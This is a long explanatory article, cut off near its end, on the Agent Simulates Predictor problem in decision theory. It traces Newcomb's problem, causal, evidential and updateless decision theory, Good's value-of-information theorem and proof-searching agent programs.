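# The Agent Simulates Predictor problem: how choosing act by act can make a more capable agent lose

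## Newcomb's problem and the rules for choosing in it, 1969–2010

Agent Simulates Predictor (ASP) is a problem in decision theory, the study of which available act a rational agent should choose. The computer scientist Gary Drescher posed it, and Vladimir Slepnev, a writer on the online forum LessWrong, published it in 2011. It is a variant of Newcomb's problem, a much older puzzle in which someone predicts what the agent will do and sets the rewards accordingly. The predictor is usually far cleverer than the agent, but in ASP the agent is the cleverer one and can work out what the predictor has predicted. A natural line of reasoning then leaves the agent with $1,000, where a simpler agent would have received $1,000,000. Writers on ASP disagree about how that can happen and whether the agent is at fault. They all assume familiarity with Newcomb's problem and with a few rules for choosing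 in it that philosophers and LessWrong writers had worked out by 2010.

### The two boxes

William Newcomb, a physicist in California, came up with the puzzle. According to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), it reached the Harvard philosopher Robert Nozick through a mutual friend at a cocktail party. Nozick wrote about it in his dissertation, then published an article on it in 1969. The Journal of Philosophy called what followed "Newcombmania". *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (Schmidtz and Wright, 2008) reports that Nozick returned to the problem in a 1974 essay and a 1993 book.

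An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one holding $1,000 and an opaque one. The agent may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A predictor has already forecast the choice. The opaque box holds $1,000,000 if the predictor forecast one-boxing and nothing if it forecast two-boxing. The agent knows all of this except the forecast.

| | Predictor foresaw one-boxing | Predictor foresaw two-boxing |
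|---|---|---|
| Agent one-boxes | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent two-boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nozick (1969), in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*, asked the reader to imagine a being that has often predicted the reader's own choices, and those of many similar people in this same situation, and has never been wrong to the reader's knowledge. Its prediction is therefore almost certainly right, but the puzzle does not require the predictor to be infallible or to work by magic.

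Both answers appeared at once, and Arbital's *Newcomb's Problem* summarizes the arguments for them. People who take only the opaque box tend to leave rich, while people who take both tend to leave poor. The case for taking both boxes is that the predictor has already acted, so leaving $1,000 on the table will not change whether the opaque box is full or empty. Nozick meant the puzzle as a clash of principles. Most philosophers at the time knew Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, in which the value of an act is the average of its possible payoffs, each weighted by its probability given that one performs the act. *Preface to this edition* (2016), from Cambridge University Press, recounts that Nozick set this against the principle of dominance, under which an agent should prefer an act that does better than its rival however the world turns out to be.

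Nozick found that almost everyone considered the answer obvious, but that these people "seem to divide almost evenly" over what it was (quoted in the encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem*). Later surveys found respondents still divided. In a 2009 survey of philosophers with 931 responses, 31.4% favoured two-boxing and 21.3% one-boxing. In a 2020 survey, the figures were 39.0% and 31.2%. The rest gave neither answer.

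### Causal and evidential decision theory

Philosophers turned the two answers into two general rules. Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks acts by what they would cause. Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks them by the result one should expect on learning that one had performed them. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, set the two side by side in a notation that shows how little separates them. Let a be the act, s the hidden state of the world (here, whether the opaque box is full), e the outcome and u(e) its payoff. Both rules pick the act with the highest expected payoff:

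EDT: the sum over e of P(e | a) · u(e), where P(e | a) is the sum over s of P(e | s, a) · P(s | a)

CDT: the sum over e of P(e | do(a)) · u(e), where P(e | do(a)) is the sum over s of P(e | s, a) · P(s)

EDT and CDT differ only in the last factor. An agent following EDT uses P(s | a), the probability of the hidden state given the act, so it treats the act as evidence about the box. An agent following CDT uses plain P(s). The "do" stands for an intervention, which means drawing the causal graph of the situation, deleting every arrow that leads into the act, and setting the act directly. The act then carries no information about anything upstream of it.

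If a CDT agent assigns probability q to the opaque box being full, it values one-boxing at $1,000,000q and two-boxing at $1,000,000q + $1,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more for every value of q, so the agent two-boxes no matter what it thinks the predictor did. This is the dominance argument written as arithmetic. Learning how accurate the predictor is would not change the agent's choice.

For an EDT agent, accuracy is all that matters. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever way the agent chooses. Then:

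- one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000;
- two-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $990 + $10,010 = $11,000.

One-boxing has a far higher expected payoff, so the agent one-boxes, and it would still do so with a much less accurate predictor. If the predictor's accuracy is p, one-boxing is worth 1,000,000p and two-boxing is worth 1,000p + 1,001,000(1 − p), which simplifies to 1,001,000 − 1,000,000p. The two are equal when p = 0.5005, so by this rule one-boxing is better whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. The threshold depends on the ratio of the two prizes. With $100,000 in the transparent box, it would rise to 55%.

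An EDT agent also has a reply to the dominance argument. The course text *Evidential and Causal Decision* requires the states in an evidentialist's decision table to be probabilistically independent of the acts. "Full" and "empty" don't meet this condition, because one-boxers are more likely than two-boxers to find the box full. The table can instead use the states "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong", which are independent of the acts. If the predictor is right, the one-boxer gets $1,000,000 and the two-boxer gets $1,000. If the predictor is wrong, the one-boxer gets $0 and the two-boxer gets $1,001,000. Neither act is better in both states, so the dominance argument no longer applies. A defender of CDT will answer that this only changes how the problem is described, and that the agent's choice still has no effect on what is in the box.

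Newcomb's problem matters outside philosophy because the predictor doesn't have to be very accurate. Everitt and colleagues point out that if the stakes are high enough, a predictor only slightly better than chance creates the same kind of problem. Their examples are spouses judging each other's faithfulness and employers judging how trustworthy their employees are. They also mention a predictor with access to an artificial agent's source code, which is the kind of predictor in ASP.

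CDT seems to give a better answer than EDT in some other problems. The same paper describes a world with a parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats and also gives them unpleasant symptoms. Someone hands the agent a kitten. Petting it is pleasant, but people who pet kittens are more likely to have the parasite. An EDT agent doesn't pet the kitten, because petting it would be evidence of infection. A CDT agent pets it, because petting doesn't cause infection. Most readers side with CDT here, including many who one-box in Newcomb's problem. Anyone who wants to one-box and also pet the kitten needs a third rule, or at least an account of why the two cases differ.

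### Acts and policies

Both rules, as stated, choose act by act, and this shared feature matters more for ASP than their disagreement does. At the moment of acting, the agent picks the act with the best expected result given everything it knows. The alternative is to choose a policy, a rule that assigns an act to every situation or piece of information the agent might meet. For an agent that acts many times, Everitt and colleagues define a policy as a function from the history so far to the next act. An agent that selects a policy compares whole policies by their expected results, calculated before the information arrives, and then follows the best one.

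The difference hardly matters for an agent alone in its environment, because the best policy is normally to pick the best act in each situation. It starts to matter when someone else can predict what the agent will do.

The standard illustration is named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. A traveller is stranded in the desert. A driver who reads people extremely well comes by and will take the traveller to town only if he foresees that the traveller will pay him once there. In the version in *UDT1.01 The Story So Far*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, the price is $10,000 and the driver is a near-omniscient being called Omega. Suppose the traveller cares only about survival and money, and that nobody can enforce the debt.

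Once the traveller is safe in town, refusing to pay is the better act by $10,000, because the ride is over and paying gains him nothing. But a traveller who reasons like this never reaches town, because the driver foresees the refusal and leaves him in the desert. If the traveller's life is worth L dollars to him, the policy "pay once in town" is worth L − 10,000, and the policy "do not pay" is worth nothing, because whoever holds it dies in the desert. So if L exceeds $10,000, paying is the better policy, even though refusing is the better act at the only moment when he has to choose.

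An EDT agent in town refuses to pay, just as a CDT agent does. It already knows that the driver rescued it, so the probability of rescue is 1 whether or not it pays, and its choice is not evidence about the rescue. In Newcomb's problem, an EDT agent one-boxes because it does not yet know what the opaque box contains, so its choice is evidence about the contents. If it learned the contents before choosing, it would take both boxes.

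A CDT agent would gladly bind itself in advance if it could. A binding promise made in the desert, before the driver reads the traveller's face, causes the rescue, and CDT counts such effects. The same holds for a commitment to one-box made before the predictor's forecast. But neither kind of agent will find a reason to pay if it arrives in town unbound. Everitt and colleagues use the term time inconsistency for cases where an agent makes a plan and then abandons it although everything has gone as foreseen. They attribute this to bad planning, because the agent has misjudged its own later acts. One example is the traveller who sincerely intends to pay but decides against it in town, as the driver predicts.

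Others can also exploit an agent that loses in this way. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe a blackmailer who can predict an artificial trading agent perfectly from its source code. He has built a computer virus that will cost the agent at least $150 million unless it wires him $100 million within a day. The virus would hurt him too, so he releases it only if he is sure the agent will pay. Once the virus is out, a CDT agent pays because it would lose more by refusing. The blackmailer predicts this and releases the virus. He would not release it if the agent's policy were to refuse.

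EDT loses money in their companion case. The agent assigns a 0.4% probability to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, again a perfect predictor, finds out whether the scandal is real. He then sends the agent a letter asking for $100 million if one of two things is true: there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and the agent will refuse. An EDT agent that receives the letter reasons that paying means no scandal and refusing means a scandal, so it pays the $100 million to avoid the worse news, even though paying has no influence on whether there is a scandal. An agent whose policy is to pay gets the letter whenever there is no scandal, so it loses $100 million with probability 99.6% and $150 million with probability 0.4%, an expected loss of $100.2 million. An agent whose policy is to refuse loses only what the scandal costs it, an expected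 $0.6 million.

The best policy in these examples depends on how well the other party can predict the agent. If a blackmailer releases his virus without predicting the agent's response, refusing only costs the agent another $50 million. A policy of paying drivers or defying blackmailers helps only to the extent that others' expectations match what the agent will do, so an agent choosing its policy has to estimate how closely they match.

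### Updateless decision theory

In 2009 a LessWrong contributor tried to build the link into the theory itself. Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, wrote that he saw little hope of Eliezer Yudkowsky soon publishing his own "timeless" decision theory, and that he would instead put together an alternative from ideas discussed on the forum and some of his own. It later acquired the name updateless decision theory, or UDT. (Functional decision theory, which came later, is a close relative.)

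Dai asks the reader to imagine being a decision algorithm with access to its own source code, S, and to a string X that contains all its memories and sensory data. The algorithm must output a string Y, so it must work out what follows if S, on input X, returns Y instead of some other string Z. This differs from working out what an act would cause, because it concerns the output of a computation that may run in more than one place.

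Any program that calls S as a subroutine with input X will receive Y, and one can trace what that program then does. Dai calls these immediate effects computational consequences. There are also logical consequences: if a different subroutine S′ always gives the same output as S, then fixing the output of S also fixes the output of S′, although no signal passes between them.

In the prisoner's dilemma that Soares and Fallenstein use, two identical deterministic programs must each cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. A CDT agent assigns a fixed probability r to its twin cooperating, calculates an expected payoff of 2r for cooperating and 2r + 1 for defecting, and defects. Its twin does the same, so both get 1. This calculation includes cases in which the twins act differently, which is impossible. An agent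 that considers what follows logically if its algorithm returns "cooperate" sees that the other copy must return it too, so it compares 2 for cooperating with 1 for defecting and cooperates.

To reach the physical world, Dai treats the universe as a program that contains S, or as a set of such programs if the agent is unsure which universe it lives in. The agent has preferences over how those programs run. For each possible output Y it forms a probability distribution over their execution histories, and it returns the Y with the highest expected utility. In the compact notation of McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, the agent with input X picks the Y that maximises

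EU_X(Y) = the sum over E of M(X, Y, E) · U(E),

where E is a combined execution history of all the programs, U(E) its utility, and M(X, Y, E) the probability that E happens if the algorithm returns Y on input X.

UDT is called "updateless" because it skips the step in which an ordinary Bayesian agent, on observing X, sets the probability of every world incompatible with X to zero and rescales the rest. A UDT agent keeps the original weights and uses X only to work out which outputs it is now choosing. Dai shows the effect with a problem called Counterfactual Mugging. The agent starts with $100, and Omega tosses a fair coin. On heads, Omega asks the agent for the $100. On tails, Omega pays it $10,000 if it would have handed over the $100 on heads. The coin lands heads. An agent that updates keeps its money, because it now considers only the branch in which it is asked to pay. The UDT agent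 evaluates both branches. If S returns "give" on heads, the agent ends with $0 in one branch and $10,100 in the other, an average of $5,050. If S returns "keep", it ends with $100 in both. The UDT agent therefore hands over the $100, even though it gains nothing by doing so in the heads branch.

The same analysis applies to Newcomb's problem. The world program calls the agent's algorithm twice, once for the predictor's forecast and once for the agent's choice. If S returns "one-box", the forecast was very probably "one-box" too, and the agent collects the million. If S returns "two-box", the forecast was very probably "two-box", and the agent collects $1,000. With a 99% accurate predictor, one-boxing has an expected value of $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000, as in the evidential calculation, so the agent one-boxes. UDT and EDT choose differently in the desert problem. A UDT agent standing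 outside the bank still considers the world in which the driver left it behind. It finds that the driver's forecast depends on what its algorithm returns for the input "I am in town", so it pays.

All of this depends on M, which Dai calls a "mathematical intuition subroutine" and assumes the agent has. He needs some such assumption because no agent can deduce every consequence of its own output, and he lists uncertainty about mathematical facts as an open problem. LessWrong writers soon tried a search for formal proofs in place of M. In the mugging example, the agent has to examine Omega's prediction procedure and judge its accuracy, and paying comes out best only if, according to M, the output "give" makes the forecast "give" sufficiently more likely. UDT one-boxes in Newcomb's problem under the corresponding condition. If M gave the forecast the same probability whatever S returned, the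 agent would find two-boxing better by $1,000, as a CDT agent does.

### The revision of 2010

Dai soon found a different kind of fault in his own theory. He had described UDT as if it looked for the best overall strategy, but the procedure he had written down only looked for the best output for the input it had received. He had assumed that this procedure would still find the best strategy, and in February 2010 he published a small game in which it does not.

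Omega tells the agent that it has copied the agent and numbered the two copies 1 and 2. Each copy sees its own number and must choose A or B without communicating. Each gets $10 if they choose differently and nothing if they choose alike. If copy 1 thinks that its choosing A implies that copy 2 also chooses A, then by symmetry choosing B implies that copy 2 chooses B, and both options are worth nothing. If it thinks that choosing A implies that copy 2 chooses B, then choosing B implies that copy 2 chooses A, and both options are worth $10. Either way, copy 1 has no reason to prefer one option, so it might as well choose A. But copy 2 reasons the same way and also chooses A, so both get nothing.

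One can supply an M that makes the copies give different answers. For example, it could make the copy that sees 1 certain that the other will say B, and the copy that sees 2 certain that the other will say A. But whoever supplies that M has already solved the game and given the agent the answer.

Dai fixed this in UDT 1.1 by making the agent choose the entire map from inputs to outputs. In the copying game there are four maps: both inputs lead to A, both lead to B, 1 leads to A and 2 to B, or 1 leads to B and 2 to A. The last two are worth $10 to each copy and the first two are worth nothing. The agent needs a fixed way to break the tie, such as taking the first map in alphabetical order. Both copies run the same code, so they choose the same map. Each then looks up its own number, and one says A while the other says B. In McAllister's notation, the agent maximises EU(f), the sum over E of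 M(f, E) · U(E), over all maps f that it might be implementing. This calculation does not involve the input X. When X arrives, the agent returns f*(X), where f* is the map it chose, without computing any more expected values.

*UDT1.01 The Story So Far* describes the change in terms of game theory. It treats the agent in each possible situation as a separate player, with all the players wanting the same thing. The players can still settle into an equilibrium where none of them gains by changing its move alone, even though all would do better under a different joint plan. The original UDT agent chooses its move like one of these players, while the UDT 1.1 agent chooses the whole plan, or policy. With |A| possible acts, |O| possible observations and n time steps, there are around |A| raised to the power |O|ⁿ policies to compare. Two acts, two observations and ten steps already give a number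 with more than 300 digits, so the rule can define the right choice but nobody could run it.

By 2010, the LessWrong writers who worked on UDT regarded Newcomb's problem as dealt with. The difficulties Dai still listed were how an agent should handle mathematical uncertainty, how to translate human preferences into preferences about programs, and what should happen when agents with different code and different aims meet. He was pessimistic about the last, because reasoning about logical links had failed to coordinate even two copies of the same agent. Both versions of UDT took M as given, and neither included a rule for how much the agent should work out about its predictor before choosing.

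## Drescher's argument: why an agent that can simulate its predictor loses

Drescher built his problem around that missing rule. Slepnev later dated the proposal to April 2010. In *All of Gary_Drescher's Comments + Replies*, LessWrong's record of his comments on the forum, Drescher quoted that date without correcting it. He wrote that he had distilled ASP from prisoner's dilemmas with a similar defect, which Wei Dai and others had already discussed.

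The flaw appears in Soares and Fallenstein's prisoner's dilemma if one program has enough computing power to run the other and read off its move, and the weaker program knows this. The stronger program defects, because defecting earns it 3 instead of 2 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. The weaker program can work that out without running the stronger one, so it defects too, and both get 1. Two copies of a UDT agent with equal computing power would have cooperated and got 2 each.

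Drescher carried this over to Newcomb's problem with two suppositions:

- The predictor does not simulate the agent in detail. It relies on a high-level understanding of the agent's decision theory and computing power.
- The agent runs UDT and can simulate the predictor completely.

The weaker party can predict the stronger one because predicting a result often takes far less work than producing it. Someone who knows that a shopper always buys the cheapest brand can predict the purchase without comparing prices. The suppositions also prevent an endless regress. If each party tried to predict the other by simulating it, neither simulation would finish, because each would contain the other. In ASP, only the agent simulates the other party. The predictor reasons about the kind of agent it faces, reaches a conclusion and stops.

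### How the million disappears

The agent begins by running the predictor's procedure. Because the procedure is deterministic and the agent makes no errors, the agent learns the forecast o and from then on assigns P(o) = 1.

The agent then compares its two acts. A proposition with probability 1 keeps that probability under any condition that has some chance of being true:

P(o | a) = P(o and a) / P(a) = P(a) / P(a) = 1.

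The agent is therefore equally certain of the forecast whether it supposes it will one-box or two-box. In Dai's notation, M, the subroutine that supplies the agent's mathematical judgements, now gives zero weight to every execution history in which the predictor's program returns anything other than o.

If o is "one-box", the opaque box is full, and the agent compares $1,000,000 for one-boxing with $1,001,000 for two-boxing. If o is "two-box", the opaque box is empty, and the agent compares $0 for one-boxing with $1,000 for two-boxing. Two-boxing pays $1,000 more in both cases, so the agent two-boxes.

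The predictor cannot run the agent, but it can reason about what the agent will do. It knows that the agent will learn the forecast, and it can work out from the comparison above that such an agent takes both boxes whatever the forecast is. So it forecasts two-boxing and leaves the opaque box empty. The agent simulates this reasoning, learns the forecast, takes both boxes, and collects $1,000.

The predictor correctly foresaw the agent's choice, and the agent correctly foresaw that prediction. Drescher objects that the agent would have done better with a decision theory that one-boxes here and that the predictor can recognise as one-boxing.

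If the predictor had forecast one-boxing, the agent would have discovered that the box was full and taken both boxes, so the forecast would have been wrong. Because the agent takes both boxes whatever forecast it discovers, only a forecast of two-boxing can be correct.

The calculation works only if the agent allows some chance that the predictor is wrong. An agent that was certain of the forecast, and certain that the predictor never errs, could deduce its own act before choosing it. The other act would then have probability 0, and the formula for P(o | a) would divide by zero. An agent that reasons with probabilities can avoid this by allowing even a tiny chance of error. The problem is harder to avoid for an agent that reasons by formal proof, as Slepnev's version of the problem, written as programs, shows.

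### Contents seen and contents computed

ASP resembles another puzzle of Drescher's, from his book *Good and Real*, in which both boxes are transparent. The agent sees the $1,000 in one box and can see whether the other holds the million. If a CDT or EDT agent sees the million, it takes both boxes, because its choice can neither change what the boxes hold nor give it any new evidence about their contents.

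In this version, as Drescher explained, the predictor works out what the agent would do on seeing the million, rather than what it will actually do, and the box is full only if the agent would take one box. If the predictor forecast actual behaviour, the rules would not determine what an agent gets if it one-boxes when the box is full and two-boxes when it is empty, because either forecast would come true. Considering only the agent's response to a full box removes this ambiguity.

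A UDT agent one-boxes here, giving up $1,000 that it can see. The sight of the money is part of its input X, but the agent does not discard the worlds that conflict with X. It finds that if its algorithm returns "one-box" on the input "the box is full", the predictor fills the box and the agent gets $1,000,000, whereas if it returns "two-box", the predictor leaves the box empty and the agent gets $1,000. Drescher defended this kind of choice in a discussion of a closely related puzzle. He argued that even an agent that can see the million may be right to think that the million would not be there if it took both boxes.

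In ASP the agent learns the same fact by calculating the box's contents from the predictor's procedure instead of looking inside, so the result enters through M rather than X. UDT keeps giving weight to worlds that conflict with what the agent observes, but M discards worlds that conflict with what the agent has calculated. The agent could have seen an empty transparent box, but the predictor's program could not have returned a different answer from the same starting point, any more than 7 × 8 could equal 54. Once the agent has done the calculation, it has no reason to give any weight to a history with a different answer.

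Here is how the three theories fare against a predictor that gets its forecast right:

| | Ordinary Newcomb | Transparent boxes | ASP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | two-boxes, $1,000 | two-boxes, $1,000 | two-boxes, $1,000 |
| EDT | one-boxes, $1,000,000 | two-boxes, $1,000 | two-boxes, $1,000 |
| UDT | one-boxes, $1,000,000 | one-boxes, $1,000,000 | two-boxes, $1,000 |

The CDT agent already lost in the ordinary Newcomb problem, so ASP adds little to the case against CDT. The new failures are those of EDT and UDT. An EDT agent one-boxes in ordinary Newcomb only because it doesn't know what the box contains, and it can learn that by calculating as well as by looking. UDT's failure is more surprising, because Dai designed the theory so that learning the state of the world would not lead the agent away from the better plan. The design achieved this for facts the agent observes but didn't account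 for facts it calculates.

### A free fact that costs a million

The agent in ASP gets accurate information for free and ends up $999,000 poorer than a one-boxer who never had it. This seems to conflict with I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that free evidence never makes a rational agent worse off in expectation. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, names an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 article by Janina Hosiasson as forerunners of the theorem.

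Good compared an agent that chooses now with one that first makes a free observation. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, reduces the proof to the order of two operations. Let e be a possible result of the observation, and let V(a, e) be what act a contributes to the expected payoff in the cases where e occurs, that is, the sum over states s of P(s and e) · u(a, s). Then:

choosing now is worth the maximum over a of [the sum over e of V(a, e)];

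looking first is worth the sum over e of [the maximum over a of V(a, e)].

Looking first can't be worth less than acting without looking, because an agent that looks can still take the act it would have taken otherwise, whatever the result. Looking is worth more if different results would lead the agent to act differently.

Ahmed and Salow (2017), in *Don't look now*, illustrate the theorem with a $1 bet at even odds on a horse, Red Rum, and a free tip. Suppose the tipster forecasts a win half the time, and the horse wins 80% of the races after such a forecast and 30% of the others. Overall it wins 55%, so betting without the tip is worth $0.55 − $0.45 = $0.10 on average. An agent that listens to the tip bets only when the tipster forecasts a win, and this policy is worth 0.5 × ($0.80 − $0.20) = $0.30 on average.

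The theorem applies to ASP even though Good had observations in mind and running a simulation is a form of thinking. Skyrms extends it to what Good called dynamic probability, in which an agent's beliefs change because it has thought some more. The extension requires the agent to trust the process, which means that its present probability for a claim, conditional on its final probability being p, must be p. An agent that can run the predictor's program without error has every reason to trust the result.

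Ahmed and Salow assume that making an observation does not affect any event on which an act's success depends, although it may change the agent's beliefs about those events. ASP satisfies this assumption in a purely causal sense. The predictor has already made its forecast when the agent starts computing, so the computation cannot empty the box. But the assumption fails in another sense, because the forecast depended on whether the agent is the kind that computes it.

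For an evidential agent, this is enough to make the theorem fail. Skyrms shows this with a variant of ordinary Newcomb in which the experimenter offers a look under the opaque box and warns that her predictions are still accurate for people who get this offer. An evidential agent refuses because it knows that it would take both boxes whatever it saw, and that this would be evidence that the opaque box is empty. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* traces the failure to a condition that this case violates. For every act the agent might choose without looking, each possible result of looking must be as likely given that act as it is given that the agent looks. Here, an empty box is unlikely given that the agent one-boxes without looking, but likely given that it looks.

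The same condition fails in ASP. Suppose the predictor is 99% accurate, and an EDT agent decides whether to run the simulation before it has calculated anything about the forecast. If it skips the simulation and one-boxes, the box is empty with probability 1%, and the expected payoff is $990,000. If it runs the simulation, it will two-box, so the box is empty with probability 99%, and the expected payoff is $11,000. These are the same expected payoffs as in the ordinary problem, so the agent would pay up to $979,000 to avoid learning the forecast.

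A CDT agent is indifferent to simulating its predictor. If it thinks the box is full with probability q, it expects $1,000,000q + $1,000 whether or not it runs the simulation, because it will two-box either way. Good's theorem therefore holds here, as Skyrms argues it does for causal theories in general. The CDT agent still leaves with $1,000. The theorem is about expectations that the agent forms by its own rule, and the CDT agent does not count the predictor's knowledge of its habits among the effects of simulating.

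*Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* disputes even the general claim for CDT. In its example, a predictor has predicted whether the agent will look out of the window to see if it is raining. If she predicted that it would look, she put $1 in a black box and nothing in a white one. If she predicted that it wouldn't, she put $2 in the white box and nothing in the black one. The agent thinks the two predictions are equally likely. If it doesn't look, it takes the white box, which is worth $1 in expectation. If it looks, it becomes confident that she predicted this and takes the black box, which is worth only $0.50 by its original probabilities. The agent does better not to look, even though looking doesn't change what is in the boxes, because deciding to look changes what it later believes and therefore which box it takes.

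An agent that sees the danger in time could, it seems, avoid it by refusing to learn the prediction. Drescher later suggested two changes to ASP that would remove this option. In the first, the agent gets nothing unless it submits a complete simulation of the predictor before choosing its boxes. In the second, the description of the problem is encrypted and the simulation is the key, so the agent learns what game it is playing only after it has simulated the predictor. To win either version, the agent has to one-box even though it knows the prediction or is about to know it.

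### Might the agent be the predictor's simulation?

Some writers have tried to get a CDT agent to one-box while still reasoning causally. A predictor might forecast a choice by simulating the agent, and a good simulation would have the same thoughts as the original. An agent facing the boxes therefore can't rule out that it is the simulation. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, calculate the result for an agent that gives each possibility a probability of one half. If it is the simulation, its choice causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty, so one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 more than two-boxing. If it is the real agent, one-boxing costs it $1,000. The expected gain from one-boxing is therefore 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

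One-boxing would be better even at a much lower probability. If c is the agent's probability of being the simulation, one-boxing is better when 1,000,000c exceeds 1,000(1 − c), or when c is above 1/1001 (about 0.1%). The reply can therefore hold even if people disagree considerably about how to assign such probabilities. Cooper and colleagues also consider a predictor that tosses a coin. On heads it decides at random whether to fill the box, and on tails it runs a simulation, so it is right 75% of the time. Two rival methods give the agent a probability of 1/4 or 1/3 of being the simulation, both far above the threshold.

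None of this helps in ASP, because Drescher's predictor runs no copy of the agent. The agent has simulated the predictor's whole computation and found no copy of itself there, so its c is 0. It could also reach this conclusion by comparing computing power. An agent that simulates the whole predictor on top of its own reasoning is doing more computation than the predictor can, so it can't be a process inside the predictor.

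Cooper and colleagues also consider the bolder idea that, even if the predictor runs no literal simulation, perhaps the agent should treat anything that is sure to act as it does as though it were an exact copy. An agent in ASP that hasn't yet computed the forecast might apply this reasoning to the predictor's abstract model of it and one-box. Once it has computed the forecast, the argument no longer works, because the agent already knows that the model two-boxes and has nothing left to decide on the model's behalf.

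Their formal results don't fill the gap either. In their main setting, the agent has a single policy that cannot vary with its situation, so it cannot respond differently to different forecasts. Their methods also require others' behaviour to change continuously with the agent's policy. For some cases where that behaviour changes abruptly, they show that no reasonable assignment of these probabilities will always reconcile CDT with the best policy.

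### Where the fault could lie

Drescher's agent looks for a particular kind of dependence between its output and the forecast. It chooses a single act, and it judges that act already knowing the forecast. Any of these three features could be why it loses the million, and we can test them by changing one at a time.

Switching between causal, evidential and logical dependence doesn't help the agent by itself, because once it knows the forecast, it finds that the forecast is the same for both acts. One LessWrong commenter concluded that the predictor might as well be a rock, since it doesn't depend on the agent's decision. Drescher granted that it doesn't depend on the decision in the sense that UDT uses, but he questioned whether that is the right sense for making decisions. He called UDT's own answer to that question "insufficient reason to agree".

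In a richer sense of dependence, the prediction depends on what the agent's algorithm returns. If the algorithm returned "one-box", a predictor that understood it would have forecast one-boxing. Drescher reasons this way about the transparent boxes. But in ASP the agent would have to suppose that a program whose output it has already computed returns something else, and then decide which other mathematical facts change along with it. In an earlier exchange about such suppositions, Drescher wrote that he knew of no worked-out theory that he found convincing. Without such a theory, proposing a better kind of dependence doesn't solve the problem.

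Choosing policies instead of acts doesn't help by itself either. UDT 1.1 chooses a map from inputs to outputs, but in ASP the agent receives only one input, the problem description, so it has only two maps to compare, "return one-box" and "return two-box". If it compares them after running the simulation, M assigns the same forecast to both, and "return two-box" comes out $1,000 ahead.

One could enlarge the menu by letting a policy specify a response to each result that the simulation might produce. Ahmed and Salow recommend something similar in place of "look before you leap". In their view an agent should make its act depend on the answer to a question, and it should choose among all the patterns of dependence, including those that prescribe the same act for every answer. In the horse-racing example, listening first and then choosing leads to the best pattern, so their advice and Good's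 agree. In ASP the four patterns have these values:

| Policy | Worth once the agent knows the box is empty | Worth once the agent knows the box is full | Worth beforehand, if the predictor correctly foresees what the agent will do |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box whatever the forecast | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| One-box if full, two-box if empty | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 or $1,000 |
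| Two-box if full, one-box if empty | $0 | $1,001,000 | no correct forecast exists |
| Two-box whatever the forecast | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

An agent that picks its policy after the simulation uses one of the two middle columns. If it knows the box is empty, the best policies are the two that prescribe two-boxing for an empty box. If it knows the box is full, the best are the two that prescribe two-boxing for a full one. Because it already knows the forecast, it two-boxes in either case, just as it would if it were choosing a single act. The predictor foresees this and leaves the box empty.

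The last column gives a different ranking, with "one-box whatever the forecast" first. The agent now judges the policies without knowing the forecast, so the forecast can differ from one policy to the next. One-boxing only if the box is full might do as well, but either forecast would then come true, so the payoff depends on how the predictor breaks the tie.

Choosing from an earlier standpoint is not enough for every agent, though. Cooper and colleagues point out that if a predictor reads its forecast from the agent's DNA at birth, a CDT agent prefers two-boxing from any standpoint after its birth. This is true even if the agent knows nothing about the forecast, because no later decision can cause an earlier reading. An EDT agent ranks one-boxing first while it does not know the forecast. But if it then runs the simulation and ranks the acts again, it will two-box, and the predictor will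 have foreseen both rankings.

To get the million, then, an agent that runs the simulation has to decide to one-box while it still treats the forecast as dependent on its policy, and has to stick to that decision after computing the forecast. It is hard to specify what the agent should know when it decides. It must know enough about the predictor to see that the forecast depends on its policy, but must not yet have worked out what the forecast is, and both the dependence and the forecast follow from the same description of the predictor.

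## The problem written as programs, and the first attempts to solve it, 2011–2012

Slepnev described the predictor exactly by writing the agent, the predictor and the payoff as computer programs. A program can then try to prove that the forecast depends on the agent's choice, and the length of the shortest proof roughly measures how much thinking this takes. He had already treated the ordinary Newcomb problem this way.

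### An agent that searches for proofs

In *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010), Slepnev imagined a deterministic world containing a deterministic agent. The world is a program, U, which takes no input and returns a payoff. The agent is a program, A, which U calls as a subroutine and which returns 1 for one-boxing or 2 for two-boxing. A has the source code of both programs, so it is ignorant only of what it has not yet worked out. Newcomb's problem becomes two lines:

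```
U():
    if A() = 2, opaque = 0; otherwise opaque = 1,000,000
    if A() = 2, return opaque + 1,000; otherwise return opaque
```

The first line does the predictor's job by running the agent's own code, as in Dai's version.

A searches all formal proofs up to some fixed length and collects theorems of the form "if A() = a, then U() = u". It then returns the a from the theorem with the highest u. Two such theorems are easy to prove. Substituting 1 for A() in both lines gives $1,000,000, and substituting 2 gives $1,000, so A returns 1. A doesn't have to examine its own code to find these proofs, because they hold for any agent that returns 1 or 2.

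The method looks as if it shouldn't work, because A returns only one of the two values and one of its two theorems therefore has a false "if" clause. In formal logic, a conditional with a false "if" clause is true whatever follows the "then". Since A returns 1, "if A() = 2, then U() = 5,000,000" is true, and so is the theorem about $1,000. A would have two-boxed if it had found a proof of the $5,000,000 statement.

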